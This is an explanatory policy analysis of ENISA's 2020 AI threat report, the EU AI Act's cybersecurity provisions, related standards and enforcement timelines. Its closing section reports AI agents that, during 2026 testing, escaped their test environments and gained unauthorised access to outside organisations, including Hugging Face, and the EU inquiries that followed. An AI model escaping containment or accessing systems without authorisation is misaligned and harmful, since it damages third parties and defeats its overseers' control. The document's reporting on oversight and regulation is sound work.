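By July 2026 attention had moved to attacks that use AI. ENISA's note on frontier AI, published on 7 July, has only brief advice on protecting AI systems, in less detail than the 2021 controls. ENISA tells defenders to secure the computers and browsers where AI agents operate, which it calls "critical new attack surfaces". It recommends access controls and "runtime AI guards", which watch a system while it is in use. It also wants developers to build constraints stronger than guardrails into their models.

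The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same day, has a similar balance. It names data and model poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection in one sentence and says organisations must assess and mitigate them in line with the AI Act. Most of the plan concerns access to powerful models, faster patching and European AI capacity.

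The plan gives ENISA a task with a date, which the 2020 recommendations did not. From the third quarter of 2026, the agency is to issue guidance on protection against AI-powered threats and on the secure integration of AI into cybersecurity operations. The 2020 report called these subjects malicious use of AI and AI to support cybersecurity. The guidance would address the security of AI systems themselves only where they are used for cybersecurity, so it would not cover a bank's credit model or a hospital's diagnostic model. The European Commission also makes a broader commitment in the plan, that ENISA will maintain guidance on using AI models and systems securely, but this is not among the key actions and has no deadline of its own.

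Research on protecting AI continues. The Commission says EU spending on AI-enabled security technology and the cybersecurity of AI will reach €200 million by the end of the current long-term budget, but does not say how much goes to each. Three large projects due to start at the end of 2026 will develop AI that detects and responds to cyberattacks, including adversarial attacks on AI.

In 2020 ENISA argued that AI must be secure before anyone relies on it for defence. But the action plan urges organisations to start using available AI for defence now, including open-source models. Attackers can now exploit flaws so quickly that waiting may well be the greater risk, but using these tools leaves defenders dependent on AI that is vulnerable to poisoning and prompt injection.

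## Did the report shape the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements?

The EU published the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in July 2024, three and a half years after ENISA's report. The Act places cybersecurity duties on the makers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable general-purpose models. Its list of attacks resembles part of ENISA's catalogue, and officials from the Commission department that drafted the Act had followed ENISA's work as observers. But other EU documents had already named several of the same attacks, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the drafters took their list from ENISA.

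### What the Act requires

The Act treats a system as high-risk if its use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who can get a loan, safety components for robot-assisted surgery, and surveillance cameras that identify people remotely. It does not list spam filters. A camera that only looks for guns may not count as high-risk, so the high-risk rules might not apply to the "policeman" backdoor.

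The AI Act's main cybersecurity rule for high-risk AI systems is Article 15, which requires them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, for which it suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, a system's maker must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

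ENISA counted insiders among its seven types of attacker, but the Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outside hacker better than an employee with permission to label images. Paragraph 5's list of attacks does not specify who carries them out, so a regulator could still apply it to a malicious employee.

The Act does not define how much security is enough. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that provision does not mention cybersecurity. Makers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but they have no similar duty to declare its resistance to attack. A buyer will see an error rate but no metric for how easily someone could poison the model. ENISA's advisers were still asking for such metrics in 2025.

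Recital 76 adds membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Under the recital, makers should also consider the ordinary computer infrastructure that the system runs on. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but do not create duties of their own.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures or misuse could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not name particular attacks, but Recital 115 mentions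 leaks, theft and unauthorised release of a model, and suggests securing its weights (parameters).

### The attacks side by side

The table compares the attacks in Article 15(5) with those in ENISA's 2020 report, the Commission's first draft of the Act (21 April 2021), and the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines and checklist.

| Article 15(5) | ENISA, December 2020 | Commission draft, April 2021 | Expert Group, 2019–2020 |
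|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | "Data poisoning", "backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets" and entries on false labels | Named | Named |
| Model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) | Covered by the transfer learning stage and the advice on supply chains | Not named | Not named |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | "Adversarial examples" | "Adversarial examples" | "Adversarial attacks" and "model evasion" |
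| Confidentiality attacks | "Data theft" and "elevation-of-privilege", among others | Not named | "Model leakage" and "model inversion" |
| Model flaws | Various mistakes and malfunctions | Named | Covered by general demands for reliability |

ENISA's report has a match for every threat listed in Article 15 of the Act, but this is weak evidence of influence. The report's catalogue has 72 distinct threat names, so it would contain a match for almost any short list of attacks on machine learning. The report's distinguishing features are its lifecycle, asset groups, threat categories and derived properties, and Article 15 uses none of them.

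The Act also separates attacks from accidents, which ENISA put in a single catalogue. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between changes in a model's output that an adversary causes and those with natural causes, such as new data that differs from the training data. In the same paper, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and try to connect the law's terms to those of machine-learning research.

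Even where the terms match, the definitions can differ. ENISA limited adversarial examples to imperceptible changes, while the Act covers any input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", so the drafters evidently did not copy ENISA's definition. The Act's definition has also remained more useful, because it should include prompt injection even though the Act never mentions it.

The April 2021 draft of the AI Act is the best place to look for the report's influence, because it came only four months after the report. The draft named three of the five items in the final list: data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks. ENISA's 2021 study had already covered all three. If ENISA influenced the additions, that study is a more likely source than the 2020 report, but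 all these terms were common in the field by 2023.

### Citations and access to the drafters

A citation of the report in the Commission's proposal or its impact assessment, SWD(2021) 84, would be the most direct evidence of its influence, because officials wrote both while deciding what the law should require. A citation in the Joint Research Centre's 2023 study of the Act's cybersecurity requirement would be weaker evidence, because that study interprets a draft that already existed. A citation there could show that Commission scientists found ENISA's work useful for explaining the requirement, but not that ENISA had inspired it.

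Anyone who says that the report shaped Article 15 should be able to point to a footnote citing the report and to the passage it supports. Without such a footnote, the claim depends on similarities between the two texts and on the drafters' opportunity to use the report. A footnote supporting only a general statement that attackers can manipulate AI would not show that the report shaped the article.

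ENISA clearly had an opportunity to influence the AI Act, because DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for the proposal, was an observer in ENISA's working group. ENISA also thanked the Commission's justice department for its comments. ENISA hoped to affect policy, writing that its threat landscape "lays the foundation for upcoming cybersecurity policy initiatives and technical guidelines".

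The timing weakens the case that the report shaped the AI Act. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, met to discuss the Act's impact assessment the day after ENISA published the report. Officials must therefore have written the first version of the assessment before the report came out, though those who followed the working group may have seen drafts of it. The board rejected that version and approved a revised one in March 2021, so officials had about three months in which they could have added material from ENISA.

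### Earlier sources for the same ideas

The Expert Group's guidelines of April 2019 listed the data, the model and the underlying infrastructure as possible targets of attack, and gave data poisoning as an example of an attack on the data. Recital 76 of the Act lists the same three targets in the same order. In February 2020, ten months before ENISA's report, the Commission's White Paper proposed requirements for resilience against open attacks and "more subtle attempts to manipulate data or algorithms". The Expert Group's checklist of July 2020 included questions for developers about data poisoning and model evasion, both of which Article 15(5) now names.

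Researchers had described both attacks years before the report. Battista Biggio and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* in 2012, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* in 2013. By 2020 any competent adviser on AI security would have named both attacks.

ENISA had also used the Expert Group's work and the research literature, so the Act and the report would resemble each other even if nobody at the Commission had read the report. Showing that the Act borrowed from ENISA would require something that appears in both and nowhere earlier. The closest candidate is probably the phrase "AI specific assets" in recital 76, since ENISA organised its report around assets and wrote of those "subject to AI-specific threats". But this is weak evidence, because "asset" is a standard term in risk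 management.

The report probably made officials more confident that the law should cover attacks on AI. There is much less reason to think that it determined which attacks they named or what they required companies to do about them.

### ENISA's role under the Act

Recital 78 says the Commission should cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Article 67 makes the agency a permanent member of the advisory forum, along with the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The forum gives non-binding technical advice to the Commission and to the AI Board, which represents the member states.

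This doesn't show that the 2020 report influenced the Act. Recital 78 bases the cooperation on ENISA's expertise and its tasks under the Cybersecurity Act, both of which the agency would have had without the report.

ENISA may have more influence through certification. Under Article 42, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. ENISA drafts these schemes at the Commission's request. A scheme for AI would let the agency propose detailed technical requirements, which it has not been able to do through its reports.

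### The European standards

Article 15 is so general that most companies will want a technical standard to follow. If they follow a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that they comply with the requirements of the Act it covers.

ENISA published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* in March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. It mainly argued that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management could address many of the risks if companies had guidance on applying them to AI. It also found gaps, for instance in tracing where data and AI components come from. ENISA organised the analysis around security properties, trustworthiness and the work of the standards bodies, and made little use of the eight threat categories from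 its 2020 report.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk systems, including one on cybersecurity. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, including the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft). The final version could still adopt ENISA's classification, which would bring the report's ideas to companies indirectly, through a standard rather than the Act itself.

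ETSI's baseline requirements, EN 304 223, are already available but do not give companies the same presumption of compliance with the AI Act. ETSI developed them from a British government code of practice. They set out 13 principles across five phases, from design to end of life. The last phase covers the disposal of data and models, which is not a stage in ENISA's lifecycle.

### The link with the Cyber Resilience Act

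A company can also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must make their products secure and handle vulnerabilities after sale. If a high-risk AI system falls under both laws, the manufacturer can assess its security under the Cyber Resilience Act and record the result in a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product meets the rules. The system then counts as compliant with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the declaration covers them.

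The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, repeated this rule in the AI Act itself to make it easier to find. The rule saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but they cannot use it to ignore attacks on machine learning. According to Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Companies still have to meet the separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

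The rule will not help every company, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own security rules. The maker of a hospital's diagnostic model, for example, would normally have to show compliance in another way.

### What applies now

Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed it, partly because the standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs and scoring exams, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

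Systems already on the market are also exempt from Article 15 unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that lawfully sells the first unit of a CV sorter in November 2027 can keep selling the same model indefinitely without meeting the article's requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage security improvements, because a company might avoid a major redesign that would fix a weakness if it would also bring the whole system under the Act.

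The European Union also gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where other product laws offer enough protection to replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 15. It left the attacks named in Article 15 unchanged. Article 15 does not mention agents, but the EU included "Agentic AI" in a new list of technologies that bodies assessing AI systems can apply to cover.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

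### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents that attacked outside organisations during testing in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the office's first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

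On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or delay them until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 may be of limited use here because it requires developers to protect their models, and in these cases it was other organisations that needed protection from the models. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks fits better. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

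The Act's exemption for research activities complicates that argument. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers have argued that the exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission will have little power under the Act to punish a company for an escape before the model's release.
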